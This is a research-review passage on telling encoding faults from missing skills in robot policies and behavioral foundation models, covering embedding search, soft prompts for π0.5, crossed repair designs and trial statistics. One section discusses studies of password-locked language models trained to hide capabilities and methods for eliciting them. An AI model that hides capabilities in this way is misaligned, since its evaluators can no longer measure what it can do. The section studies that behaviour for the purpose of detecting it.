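Riveland and Pouget found a correlation in the same direction. They trained a linear probe to distinguish "stronger" from "weaker" tasks in one sensory channel and tested it in the other, where the network had not trained on the "weaker" task. Across networks and tasks, the scores of probes like this correlated at 0.61 with success on the new task, accounting for about 37% of the variation. They probed the activity of the network that produces the responses, so the information had at least reached the policy.

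Among the image encoders that Uselis and colleagues studied, those with a smaller interaction share also supported more accurate probes on unseen combinations. The researchers then considered properties with two values each. They proved that linear probes trained on different subsets of the combinations can all classify every combination correctly and agree on the probabilities only if the properties contribute separately to the encoding and their directions are perpendicular to each other.

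The second toy encoder violates that condition. Changing red to blue moves its embedding by (2, −1), which lowers the second number, the one that selects the bin. The probe, a standard linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between "left" and "right" in the three trained goals, has its boundary where the second number is 0.2. Blue-right's second number is −0.1, so the probe misclassifies it as "left", as the policy does.

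The evidence for VLAs is thinner. *VLA Grounder* (2026) rewrote instructions for frozen models, such as by replacing "bread" with "brown round object". With the rewritten instructions, linear probes on OpenVLA's hidden states could distinguish the tasks more easily, and success also improved. This links how well probes can read the goal to success, but doesn't test whether the model encodes object and destination separately.

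A network can entangle factors in its later layers even when its input represents them separately. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) gave networks inputs that represented each factor separately, and the networks still often failed on new combinations. Their later layers had memorized the training examples and responded to a new combination by overlaying memorized ones. If a robot's policy does this, probing its goal embedding will reveal no problem, and the parallelogram vector will probably fail too.

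## Training the goal input while the policy stays frozen

In a swap or parallelogram test, the experimenter tries a vector that comes from intuition or a formula. If the policy fails with it, a better vector may still exist, and an algorithm can look for one. The experimenter freezes the policy's weights, gives the agent practice or demonstrations, and lets training change only the goal input. If success rises sharply after a few trials, the frozen policy probably had the behavior already. (The mirror test trains the policy and freezes the encoder.)

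Training can change anything from one vector to a whole encoder:

| What training changes | What the policy receives | What a gain measures |
|---|---|---|
| A single embedding | One new vector for one goal | Part of the encoding gap |
| A soft prompt | Several learned vectors among its input tokens | Part of the encoding gap, if those positions count as goal input |
| The encoder's weights | New embeddings for every goal | Part of the encoding gap, for many goals at once |
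| The choice of instructions | Sentences that can change during the attempt | Part of the encoding and sequencing gaps together |

Training the encoder, unlike the other options, lets an experimenter test the policy on goals that the new demonstrations don't cover. Suppose a robot's encoder is retrained on demonstrations of putting the cream cheese on the cabinet, and the robot then also succeeds at putting the wine bottle on the stove. The demonstrations don't show that second movement, so the frozen policy must already have had it. However, an encoder that also reads the current state, as HIQL's does, can produce a different vector at every step and so steer the policy through the task. Computing the embedding once, at the start of the attempt, prevents this.

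### Searching the embedding space of behavioral foundation models

A behavioral foundation model is an agent that learns many behaviors before it has a specific task. Its goals are reward functions instead of target states. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) asked whether these models contain better behaviors than the ones their usual goal encoding selects.

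Pretraining produces features φ(s), which describe each state with d numbers, and a policy that takes a vector z of the same length. For each z, the policy learns to maximize the reward φ(s)ᵀz. When a user supplies a new reward function r, the model applies it to recorded states and uses linear regression to find the z whose reward matches r most closely:

z_r = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ(s)r(s)].

The regression is therefore the goal encoder, and it can fail on some goals. For example, an agent might move along a track with positions −1, 0 and 1, which are equally common in the data, with its position as its only feature. If the right end earns a reward of 1, the regression gives z = 0.5, and the agent heads right. If the middle earns the reward instead, the regression gives z = 0, because no multiple of position is highest in the middle. Searching for a better z probably wouldn't help, since the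 agent only learned to head left or right during pretraining.

Gaps in the data can also cause errors. If the recorded states never include the right end, every recorded reward for that goal is 0, and so is z. A positive z would still send the agent right, so in this case a search over z could recover the behavior.

Sikchi and colleagues proposed two search methods. Both start from z_r and leave the policy's weights alone. Residual Latent Adaptation (ReLA) works on the value estimates first. The pretrained model can already estimate values for the part of the reward that the regression captured, so ReLA trains a small network to estimate the rest:

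value under r = value under φ(s)ᵀz_r + value under r − φ(s)ᵀz_r.

It then adjusts z in whichever direction raises the total.

Lookahead Latent Adaptation (LoLA) adjusts z without training a value network. It samples several vectors near the current z and runs the policy with each one from the same state for 50 to 250 steps. It scores each vector by the reward collected during the run plus the pretrained model's estimate of later reward, then moves z toward the vectors that scored better than the others. This requires repeatedly resetting the agent to the same state, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a real robot.

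The experiments covered four models and 64 simulated tasks, 45 of which involved a humanoid. Searching over z improved performance by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. After 20 episodes, LoLA gained about 10% on the simpler bodies and about 40% on the humanoid.

Updating all the policy's weights worked much worse. Performance fell at first, and on the humanoid the policy lost its abilities within a few updates and didn't recover quickly. This may reflect how hard it is to retrain millions of weights in 300 episodes more than what new weights could eventually achieve.

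These results are strong evidence of an encoding gap. On the simpler bodies, z has only 50 or 100 numbers, and the policy trained on vectors from the same space. It seems unlikely that 20 episodes could teach a new way of moving through so small an input. The successful vector isn't unique, since ReLA and LoLA ended up with different vectors that performed about equally well.

Sikchi and colleagues also investigated why z_r, the vector chosen by regression, underperformed. They ran a longer search to maximize φ(s)ᵀz_r, the regression's approximation of the reward. The policy for z_r should already be optimal for that reward, but for two of the models the search still found improvements of roughly 10–15%. So part of the problem was that pretraining hadn't fully matched each vector to its behavior. Searching with the true reward worked better still, which suggests that the regression had also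 lost important information about the task.

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, found better vectors without collecting any new experience of the task, so practice can't explain the improvements. They attached rewards to recorded states and used the pretrained model to estimate how often each z would lead the agent to those states. They then adjusted z to favor states with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the vector that regression produced.

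### A soft prompt for π0.5

The soft prompts in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) are much larger inputs, and the researchers trained them on demonstrations. Most of the work is about detecting objects in images, but one experiment adapts a frozen π0.5 to three simulated kitchen tasks. For each task, the researchers used ten demonstrations to train either a soft prompt or LoRA weights. They then tested each version in 60 attempts with new layouts and object positions. These are the success rates, in percent:

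| What they trained | Trained numbers | Counter to cabinet | Turn on faucet | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| Prompt in the vision-language part | 16,384 | 1.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt in both parts | 49,152 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 21.7 |
| Prompt in both parts, stopped early | 49,152 | not tested | not tested | 45.0 |
| LoRA in the vision-language part | 19.6 million | 23.3 | 21.7 | 66.7 |
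| LoRA in both parts | 26.5 million | 26.7 | 26.7 | 78.3 |

The prompt's position made a large difference. π0.5's movements come from an action expert, which reads the internal vectors of the vision-language part. Adding learned vectors only to the vision-language part didn't help with the cabinet task, and no prompt length, learning rate or training time reliably changed that. When the researchers also added them at the action expert's input, success rose to 23.3%.

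This experiment found no encoding gap on the cabinet task if goal input means only the place where instructions normally enter the network. The gap is at least 18 points if the action expert's input also counts, but instructions never enter the network there, so improving how π0.5 encodes sentences could not close it.

The prompt may also have given π0.5 a new behavior. On the drawer task, the prompt fit the ten demonstrations as closely as it did on the other tasks, but success fell from 30.0% to 21.7%. The researchers conclude that the prompt replaced a competent behavior with one too specific to the demonstrations, and they call it an "override" of the frozen policy. If a prompt can impose a behavior on this task, it might have done so on the other two.

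The drop from 18 to 13 successes in 60 attempts could easily be due to chance. Stopping the training early produced 27 successes, but the researchers chose the stopping point partly from one of the three runs counted in that figure. The gains on the cabinet and faucet tasks, from 3 successes to 14 and 19, are harder to attribute to chance.

Two facts also suggest that π0.5 already had some of the skills it needed. It had trained on data from the same simulated kitchens with the same robot, so it had probably seen similar movements. The test scenes were new, so a replayed movement would often have missed the object, and the frozen policy must have done at least some of the adapting to each scene.

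### Learning which instructions to give

Training can also be restricted to ordinary sentences. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) treats the choice of instruction as the action in a reinforcement learning problem. In its method, Semantic Action Reinforcement Learning (SARL), a separate vision-language model proposes a few instructions based on the camera image. SARL learns a value Q(s, ℓ) for giving instruction ℓ in state s, and chooses among the proposals with probability proportional to exp(Q). A frozen VLA based on π0.5 then carries out the chosen instruction. To keep the problem small, SARL stores the first 32 to 100 proposals and then chooses only from those.

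On Libero-10, a suite of ten long tasks, SARL improved the VLA on five, matched its performance on one that the VLA already did well, and made no progress on four. No other method solved those four either. On four real-world tasks, success rose from near zero to as much as 80% after 60–100 episodes, although each success rate is based on only ten attempts.

Dividing a task into steps was part of the benefit, but the wording of each step also mattered. For comparison, Bhatia and colleagues let the vision-language model choose the instructions based on the attempt so far. This worked better than giving the VLA the whole task at once, but much worse than SARL. For example, when the model named a hammer, the robot grabbed a spoon, but "move right" brought the gripper to the hammer. The word "drop" made the robot release a piece of sushi before it reached the bowl. The robot could make the right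 movements in both cases, so these look like faults in how individual words are encoded.

How much skill the VLA must already have had depends on how often SARL could change the instruction. In the simulated tasks, each instruction lasted 120 time steps and an attempt lasted at most 600, so SARL chose at most five instructions and the VLA had to produce long stretches of behavior by itself. On the real robot, SARL could choose a new instruction at every step, for up to 160 steps, and the instructions included simple directions. SARL might have steered the arm almost as if with a joystick, so these results are weaker evidence that the VLA had each skill as a whole.

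However, before SARL began to learn, the researchers also collected three demonstrations of each real-world task by having a person give the VLA a new instruction from time to time. Those demonstrations already proved that some sequence of instructions could make the frozen VLA complete the task.

In the simulated experiments, Bhatia and colleagues gave SARL an extra command that returns the arm to its starting position using a conventional controller, not the VLA. They found this command necessary for joining one skill to the next, which suggests that the VLA often couldn't begin a skill from where the previous one ended. Because the controller supplied a movement that the frozen policy may have lacked, the improvement on the five tasks doesn't measure only the sequencing and encoding gaps.

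The extra command also complicates the comparison with two methods that kept the original instruction. One adjusts the random noise from which the VLA generates its movements, and the other adds small corrections to those movements. Neither could learn some of the tasks at all. Bhatia and colleagues argue that the original instruction led the VLA to behave so wrongly that small adjustments couldn't fix it. That is plausible, but in simulation neither method could send the arm home.

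### Telling elicitation from teaching

Researchers face a similar problem when fine-tuning improves a language model, because training may have elicited a capability the model already had or taught it a new one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, 2024) studied models that were known to have certain capabilities but had been trained to hide them unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover a hidden capability completely. Fine-tuning on one capability could also unlock others, even those with different passwords. Demonstrations of one task can't contain the answers to another, so improvement on the other tasks is better evidence of elicitation than improvement on the trained task.

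Deliberately hidden capabilities may be unusually easy to recover, though, and in ordinary cases nobody knows in advance whether the capability is there. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden capability and an absent one can produce the same score before training, and that both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the model has to absorb along the way. A model's loss on an example can be expressed as the number of bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions. Their measure, excess description length, adds up how much worse the model did on each new example than the finished model does on test data:

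EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss).

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 5 bits and finish with a test loss of 1 bit:

| | Loss on examples 1 to 6, before training on each | EDL |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 bits |
| Taught | 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 14 bits |

The first model needed only one example to find the right behavior, while the second had to learn it gradually. (The numbers are invented.) *Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Its controlled experiments link the difference to what the model already knew. The measure doesn't transfer directly to π0.5, because that model's training loss is an error in predicted movements, not a number of bits.

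Counting trained parameters is simpler. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10–100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These thresholds come from language models and may not hold for robots, but in both cases an input that can carry less information can also add less new skill.

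The three robot and simulation studies differ enormously in this respect. The table gives the most that each trained input could convey in one attempt, counting 16 bits per number:

| Trained input | What training chooses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SARL's instructions on Libero-10 | 5 choices among 32 stored sentences | 25 bits |
| Embedding for the simpler bodies | 50 or 100 numbers | 800 or 1,600 bits |
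| Soft prompt in π0.5's vision-language part | 16,384 numbers | 262,144 bits |
| Soft prompt in both parts of π0.5 | 49,152 numbers | 786,432 bits |

Twenty-five bits are too few to specify 600 steps of arm movement. Each of the kitchen robot's actions consists of 12 numbers, so if a demonstration lasts 300 steps, its actions take up 57,600 bits at 16 bits per number, without compression. The larger soft prompt could hold the actions from all ten demonstrations. It may not have stored them, and π0.5 may not have been able to read them back, but the prompt's size doesn't rule out teaching.

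A more careful count would use the smallest input that still works. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, did something similar for language models. They looked for the shortest program that adapts a model to a task, counting any prompts, training examples or new weights in the program's length, but not the original model. A program of only 4,358 bits raised one model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from under 30% to 72.2%. But a smaller model's math score stopped improving only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. It is hard to call a capability merely hidden when it takes that much added information to produce it. These lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program might exist.

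### When training the input doesn't help

A failed search is harder to interpret because the training method may be too weak. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on language models with capabilities hidden behind a password. Fine-tuning worked best, and prompts containing a few examples worked moderately well. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states, was ineffective. Someone who had tried only steering might have concluded that the models lacked the capabilities.

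The object-detection experiments in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* include a possible case of missing knowledge. The researchers adapted a general vision-language model to 20 specialized image sets, using ten labeled images for each. On the medical images, neither prompts nor new weights raised the model above 1.0 on a 100-point accuracy scale. A specialist detector reached 35.3 after training on the same ten images, so they contained enough information to learn from. The researchers conclude that the general model lacked the necessary knowledge. As a rule, they recommend attributing a failure to missing knowledge rather than phrasing if a short search over soft prompts leaves performance near zero.

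That conclusion may be right, but the specialist had scored only 0.4 on the medical images before training, so it also seemed to lack the knowledge, and ten images were enough to supply it. The general model may be poor at marking positions precisely, since it has to write the coordinates of each box as text, or ten images may be too few to retrain it. The result shows that the general model was hard to adapt, but doesn't establish exactly what it lacked.

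The rule's diagnosis is also questionable in the same researchers' robot experiment. π0.5 scored near zero on the cabinet task with the first prompt, which the rule would have counted as missing knowledge, but it did better with a prompt that also reached the action expert.

The drawer task also shows that search can miss a better input. π0.5 succeeded in 30.0% of attempts with its ordinary input, yet full training ended with an input that did worse. LoRA's 78.3% success rate on the drawer therefore doesn't measure how much π0.5 had to learn, because an untried prompt might have closed some of the gap.

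Choosing settings on a small number of images can also make a prompt look more effective than it is. When the researchers trained soft prompts for a second vision-language model, they chose the settings that did best on a few held-out images. Averaged over eight sets of images, the chosen prompts appeared to improve accuracy by 11.0 points on the held-out images, but improved it by only 0.8 points on the test images. On three of the eight sets, the model did better without any prompt.

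### Controls for a trained input

Like a swap, a search needs a positive control, such as recovering a familiar behavior from an uninformative starting input. Sikchi and colleagues' experiments suggest this test would be hard to pass. When their methods didn't start from the vector produced by regression, they took much longer to reach the same performance, and some never reached it.

A trained input should also work from new starting states. The kitchen experiments used new scenes, but some may have closely resembled a demonstration. Plotting success against each test scene's distance from the nearest demonstration would help check this. If the robot succeeds only in the closest scenes, training the prompt has probably taught it only the demonstrated movements.

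The experimenter can also shrink the trained input until it stops working. If eight learned vectors do as well as 32, the other 24 weren't needed to convey the task. An even stricter test is to translate the learned input into words. In the soft-prompt experiments on object detection, the model described the objects with the prompt in place, and its descriptions were turned into a written instruction. That instruction scored 12.5, compared with 14.7 for the best soft prompts and 12.2 for an instruction produced the same way without a soft prompt, so the words captured very little of what the prompts had added.

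The most direct control is to repeat the training on a network that lacks the skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their adaptation methods to a language model with random weights and to the pretrained version. On math problems, the best result was 1.1% for the random network and 67.6% for the pretrained one, so nearly all of the performance depended on pretraining. On an instruction-following test, the random network reached 26.6% and the pretrained one 68.5%, so the first 26.6 points did not require pretraining.

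A robot policy with random weights is too weak a control because it can't even move the arm smoothly. A fairer control is a second policy trained on the same data, minus every demonstration of the skill being tested. The experimenter then trains the same kind of soft prompt for each policy, using the same ten demonstrations. If the second policy improves as much as the first, the skill is coming from the prompt training. If only the first improves, it was probably relying on something it had already learned.

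## Combining the tests when they disagree

An agent can pass one test and fail another. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 in scenes from LIBERO-Object. At every step, they replaced the vectors that the action-producing part of the model reads with vectors computed from another task's instruction and opening camera image. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, but it never completed the other task.

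The swap showed that these vectors influence where the arm goes. The arm did not finish the task, but it probably had the skill, because π0.5 had trained on these tasks. The replacement vectors also carried an old image of a different scene, so the model had lost its current view of the objects. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what the arm can do, though a tester who recorded only completed tasks might conclude that the arm lacked the skill.

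### What each test rules out

| Test and what it needs | Positive result | A positive result rules out | A negative result rules out | Gap it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the attempt (recordings) | The agent competently does something else | General clumsiness as the main cause | Confusion about the object, if the agent goes elsewhere when told to | None |
| Auditing the data (training data) | The data show the behavior from the states where the agent needs it | A lack of examples | Copying from these data as the source of any success | None |
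| Rewording the goal (trials) | A new wording works | A missing skill as the main cause | Nothing | Encoding, from below; skill, from above |
| Giving intermediate goals (trials) | The agent reaches the final goal | A missing skill as the main cause | Nothing | Skill, from above |
| Probing (hidden states) | The probe works on new combinations | Loss of the information before that layer | A simple linear code at that layer, if the probe had enough examples | None |
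| Swapping in a fixed embedding (hidden states, trials) | The agent reaches the goal | A missing skill as the main cause | Nothing | Encoding, from below; skill, from above |
| Training the goal input (weights, demonstrations or practice, trials) | The agent reaches the goal | A missing skill, if the input is too small to hold the behavior | Nothing | The same as a swap, on the same condition |

The bounds follow from the definitions of the gaps. If the agent succeeds at rate r with one fixed input, the encoding gap is at least r minus its ordinary success rate, and the skill gap is at most the reference agent's rate minus r. If the agent needs a sequence of inputs to reach r, only the bound on the skill gap holds.

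Every bound in the table comes from a success, so none of these tests can prove a skill gap. When a success and a failure seem to conflict, the success should usually count for more, as long as it recurs in new trials.

Some results only seem to conflict because the tests measure different things. Jiang and colleagues found that their robots mostly kept going for the original object when the instruction named a new one. However, changing the instruction still changed the actions the policies predicted, and probes could read the newly named target.

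The table lists the tests roughly from least to most work. Scoring and auditing use recordings and data that the tester may already have. They show which failures deserve more trials, but they can't measure a gap. Rewording and intermediate goals need only a working agent, and either can make a missing skill unlikely before anyone looks inside the network. Probing comes before swapping because it can suggest which vector to try. Training the input comes last because it takes the most work and may teach the agent the behavior being tested. On a real robot, where each trial takes a person's time, it may be better to probe before giving intermediate goals.

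Rewording the instructions is an easy test to skip, but it can show that much of a failure comes from the wording. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 always succeeded when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". They also searched for the best wording of 12 tasks for a frozen π0. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that named something absent from its fine-tuning data. The best wordings reduced the gap to 3 points, so most of the apparent trouble with new objects came from the wording.

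### Training the encoder, the policy, both or neither

A crossed design compares the two repairs directly. The experimenter makes four copies of the failing agent and leaves one unchanged. The same demonstrations of the failed goal then train only the encoder in one copy, only the policy in another, and both in the last. All four attempt the goal in the same new scenes. Each row below gives invented success rates, in percent, for a different agent:

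| Neither | Encoder only | Policy only | Both | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 15 | 78 | A fault in the encoding |
| 10 | 15 | 75 | 78 | A missing skill |
| 10 | 75 | 70 | 80 | Either repair suffices, so the cause is unknown |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 75 | Both parts need to change |

If training the encoder raises success to 75% and training the policy hardly helps, the frozen policy could already do most of what the goal required. The encoding gap is then at least 65 points, provided the retrained encoder computes its vector once, at the start of the attempt. If only policy training helps, a missing skill is the natural explanation, but the policy may already have been able to make the movement and learned to make it in response to a different vector.

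When either repair works alone, the two must be fixing mostly the same failures, because they add 65 and 60 points separately but only 70 together. This can happen in the toy arm when its encoder has a slightly wrong vector for "right". Correcting that vector fixes the problem. Training the policy to treat any goal whose second number is above −0.3 as "right" also fixes it, because that threshold separates the two left-bin goals (−0.5 and −1.5) from the two right-bin goals (0.9 and −0.1). The policy change compensates for the encoder's fault without teaching the arm any new movement.

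A successful repair therefore doesn't prove what caused the failure. The closest published experiment to a crossed design, which used image classifiers, makes the same point. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, added noise to one part of a trained network and then retrained one part at a time. The network has three blocks of layers followed by a last layer. These are some of the resulting accuracies, in percent:

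| Part retrained | Noise in first block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 62.0 | 91.8 |

Retraining the damaged part always worked. But when the damage was in the last layer, retraining the third block worked equally well, so someone who tried only that repair would have blamed the wrong part. Retraining the last layer only partly made up for damage to the third block.

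A two-layer network shows why compensation works only sometimes. Its output is vᵀφ(Bx), where B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the last layer's, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a new task doubles every correct output. Doubling v solves it, and so does doubling B, because φ(2Bx) = 2φ(Bx). If the task instead reverses the sign of every output, reversing the sign of v still works, but if all the numbers in v are positive, no choice of B can produce a negative output. Lee and colleagues proved more generally that retraining the last layer can always correct a rescaled output, but retraining the first layer sometimes can't.

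Edits to hidden states have the same weakness. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to choose 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads (small units that move information between words) that seemed to represent truthfulness. Simple edits to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, the random ones worked just as well, so the first result was weaker evidence than it first looked. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as training the full model, though none of the five heads had scored well on the probes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the place where a language model appears to store a fact doesn't predict which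 layer is best to edit.

The crossed design is better at finding a repair that works than at explaining the failure. The comparison is also unfair if one part has far more trainable weights than the other. A tester can check for this by damaging a known part of a working agent, as Lee and colleagues did, and seeing whether the design identifies that part.

### Two goals that need opposite repairs

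The evidence is stronger if two goals respond in opposite ways. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time at each of two goals. Training the encoder raises success to 75% on goal A and 15% on goal B, while training the policy raises it to 15% on A and 75% on B. The results on goal A alone could be explained by encoder training being the more powerful repair in general. The results on goal B make that unlikely, because a more powerful repair should have worked better there too.

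Neuropsychologists call the corresponding pattern in patients a double dissociation. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies describes two well-known cases. A patient known as HM could repeat a string of digits normally but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. Another, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but committed new material to long-term memory normally. HM's case alone is consistent with lasting memory depending on short-term memory plus something extra, but KF's case counts against that dependence.

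As Davies explains, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, the useful pattern is one in which each repair beats the other on one of the goals. Suppose instead that the agent reaches goal A 60% of the time and goal B 40% after encoder training, and goal A 80% and goal B 90% after policy training. Although each repair seems to favor a different goal, policy training did better on both, so it may just be the stronger repair, with goal B more sensitive to the difference.

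*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a short proof that a single quantity can't explain why encoder training does better on goal A while policy training does better on goal B. The proof assumes that success at both goals depends only on that quantity, such as the amount of useful training, and never falls as it rises. The result on goal A would then mean that encoder training supplied more of the quantity than policy training did, but the result on goal B would mean that it supplied less, which is a contradiction.

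The proof assumes that success never falls as the quantity rises. Dunn and Kirsner argued in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988) that a single process can mimic a double dissociation, and they returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). In a reply, *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij showed that without an assumption like this, a single process is consistent with any pattern of results.

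This objection applies fully to neural networks, because more training can make them worse. The soft prompt for π0.5's drawer task did better when training stopped early. If success at goal A peaks after 100 updates and then declines, while goal B needs 1,000 updates, two repairs that differ only in speed could produce a perfect crossover. The tester can check for this by plotting success at both goals throughout training.

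Dunn and Kirsner's alternative, reversed association, requires success at two goals to rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. A crossed design can show both patterns if retraining both the encoder and the policy raises success at both goals, while retraining only the encoder favors one goal and retraining only the policy favors the other. But this doesn't establish that the encoder and policy work independently. Kadlec and van Rooij proved that two processes can produce a reversed association even when one completely determines the other. Encoders and policies trained end to end also depend on each other, since each has adapted to the other.

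Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, illustrates a different problem. One person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but that doesn't mean that people digest the two foods with separate systems, and nearly all the machinery is in fact shared. This problem matters less for a network, because the tester chose the boundary between encoder and policy and knows which weights changed, whereas neuropsychologists were using the damage to find the boundaries.

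Chater's point about backup strategies applies more directly. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write well with it, even though they normally use the right hand for both. A retrained encoder might likewise find a vector that makes the arm reach the goal by an unusual route. The retraining's success would depend on whether such a backup route existed, and wouldn't show what was wrong with the original one.

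Differences between the goals can also produce a double dissociation. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small network on 200 patterns that followed a rule and 20 exceptions. When the exceptions were about 30 times as frequent, certain amounts of two kinds of damage could produce a crossover, even though the network had no separate modules. The two goals used to test a robot should therefore be similar in how often their parts appear in the training data and how closely they resemble familiar tasks. Bullinaria also found that many double dissociations in very small networks disappear in larger ones, where no single unit matters much, so these are less of a worry for VLAs, which are far larger.

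Finally, the pattern can arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were the two ends of a bell curve of performance. Suppose a tester tries each repair ten times on each of 50 goals, and every true success rate is 50%. On average, one or two goals will score at least 70% with the encoder repair and at most 30% with the policy repair, and one or two will show the opposite. A tester who picked out the most extreme pair would seem to have found a double dissociation, even though the two repairs work equally well on every goal.

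### How many trials are enough

Robot studies often report ten attempts per task. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express how uncertain such a result is. For k successes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the intervals for every possible score out of ten. Eight successes give about 0.49 to 0.94, ten successes give 0.72 to 1.00, and ten failures give 0 to 0.28. So π0's ten failures with the cream cheese don't exclude a true success rate of, say, 20%.

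Comparisons are even less certain. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%), which still left an 11% chance that the second policy was better. In the crossed design, ten trials of each version will usually distinguish a true success rate of 75% from one of 15%, but distinguishing 75% from 70% takes about 1,250 trials of each.

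*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) notes that the interval also leaves out variation between training runs and any bias from choosing the best checkpoint. A crossed design should therefore repeat each repair with several random seeds. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, in which case 20 trials carry less information than 20 independent ones.

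The interval is also misleading for the best embedding found in a search. Suppose a tester tries 50 embeddings ten times each, and every one has a true success rate of 30%. There is a 91% chance that the best succeeds at least six times, and the Wilson interval for six out of ten starts at 31%. The best embedding's interval will therefore exclude the true rate in 91% of such searches, rather than the intended 5% or so.

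The winner therefore needs separate trials, preferably in scenes the search didn't use. Watts and Cui chose each wording of π0's instructions on 18 layouts and tested it again on all 24, and the six new layouts alone gave the same improvement. They also compared 426 pairs of similar instructions for π0.5, counting a difference as significant if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. As they point out, about 21 pairs would pass that test by luck alone without a correction.

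### Diagnosing the toy arm

Suppose the toy arm has to put the blue cube in the right bin, the one combination missing from its training. It sometimes drops things, so it succeeds about 90% of the time at familiar goals. A reference arm trained on all four combinations succeeds 95% of the time at the new one. The tester gets these results (all invented), with the cubes in new positions for every trial:

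| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 2 successes in 50 |
| Scoring the 48 failures | In 45, the arm puts the blue cube in the left bin |
| Auditing the data | The arm carries only the red cube to the right bin |
| "Blue-left", then "red-right" once the arm has gripped the cube | 43 successes in 50 |
| Search for one fixed embedding | The best candidate succeeds in 2 of 50 fresh trials |

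Scoring suggests a fault in the encoding, because the arm handles the blue cube well but takes it to the wrong place. The audit doesn't rule out a missing skill. However, the frozen policy succeeds 86% of the time when given the right sequence of intermediate goals, so the skill gap is only about 9 points.

The search for a single embedding seems to contradict this. If its result is correct, the encoding gap is zero and the sequencing gap is 82 points, so the arm would need a planner and a better encoder wouldn't help. This could be true because every demonstration that ended at the right bin involved the red cube, so the policy might carry things there only while its input encodes "red". In that case, switching instructions would work, but no fixed input would. But the search may also have missed a vector that works.

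A positive control can help decide by running the same search on a familiar goal. The tester starts from the vector for blue-left, (1, −1), and searches for one that puts the red cube in the left bin. The encoder's own vector for that goal, (−1, −1), works about 90% of the time, but the search doesn't find it. The search only tried changes of up to 0.3 in each number, and the policy responds only to signs, so every candidate produced the same behavior and there was no improvement to guide the search. Its failure on blue-right is therefore no evidence that a good embedding doesn't exist.

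The tester next tries the parallelogram vector, (1, 1), and holds it fixed throughout. The arm succeeds in 41 of 50 attempts, or 82%. The shortfall of 91 points now divides into about 9 for skill, 4 for sequencing and 78 for encoding. The 4 points come from a difference of two successes and could easily be due to chance. The encoding gap is much less likely to be. The Wilson interval for 41 of 50 starts at 0.69 and the one for 2 of 50 ends at 0.13, so even a cautious estimate of the gap is over 50 points.

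The last step is to choose a repair. The tester trains the encoder alone and the policy alone on the same 20 demonstrations of blue-right, then tests both the new goal and the old one it resembles:

| What the tester trains | Blue-right | Blue-left |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Encoder only | 42 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Policy only | 40 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Only the encoder repair adds the new goal without losing the old one, although the two repairs look equally good on blue-right alone. This arm's encoder gives both sentences the vector (1, −1), so the policy responds to both in the same way, and training it to go right for one makes it go right for the other.
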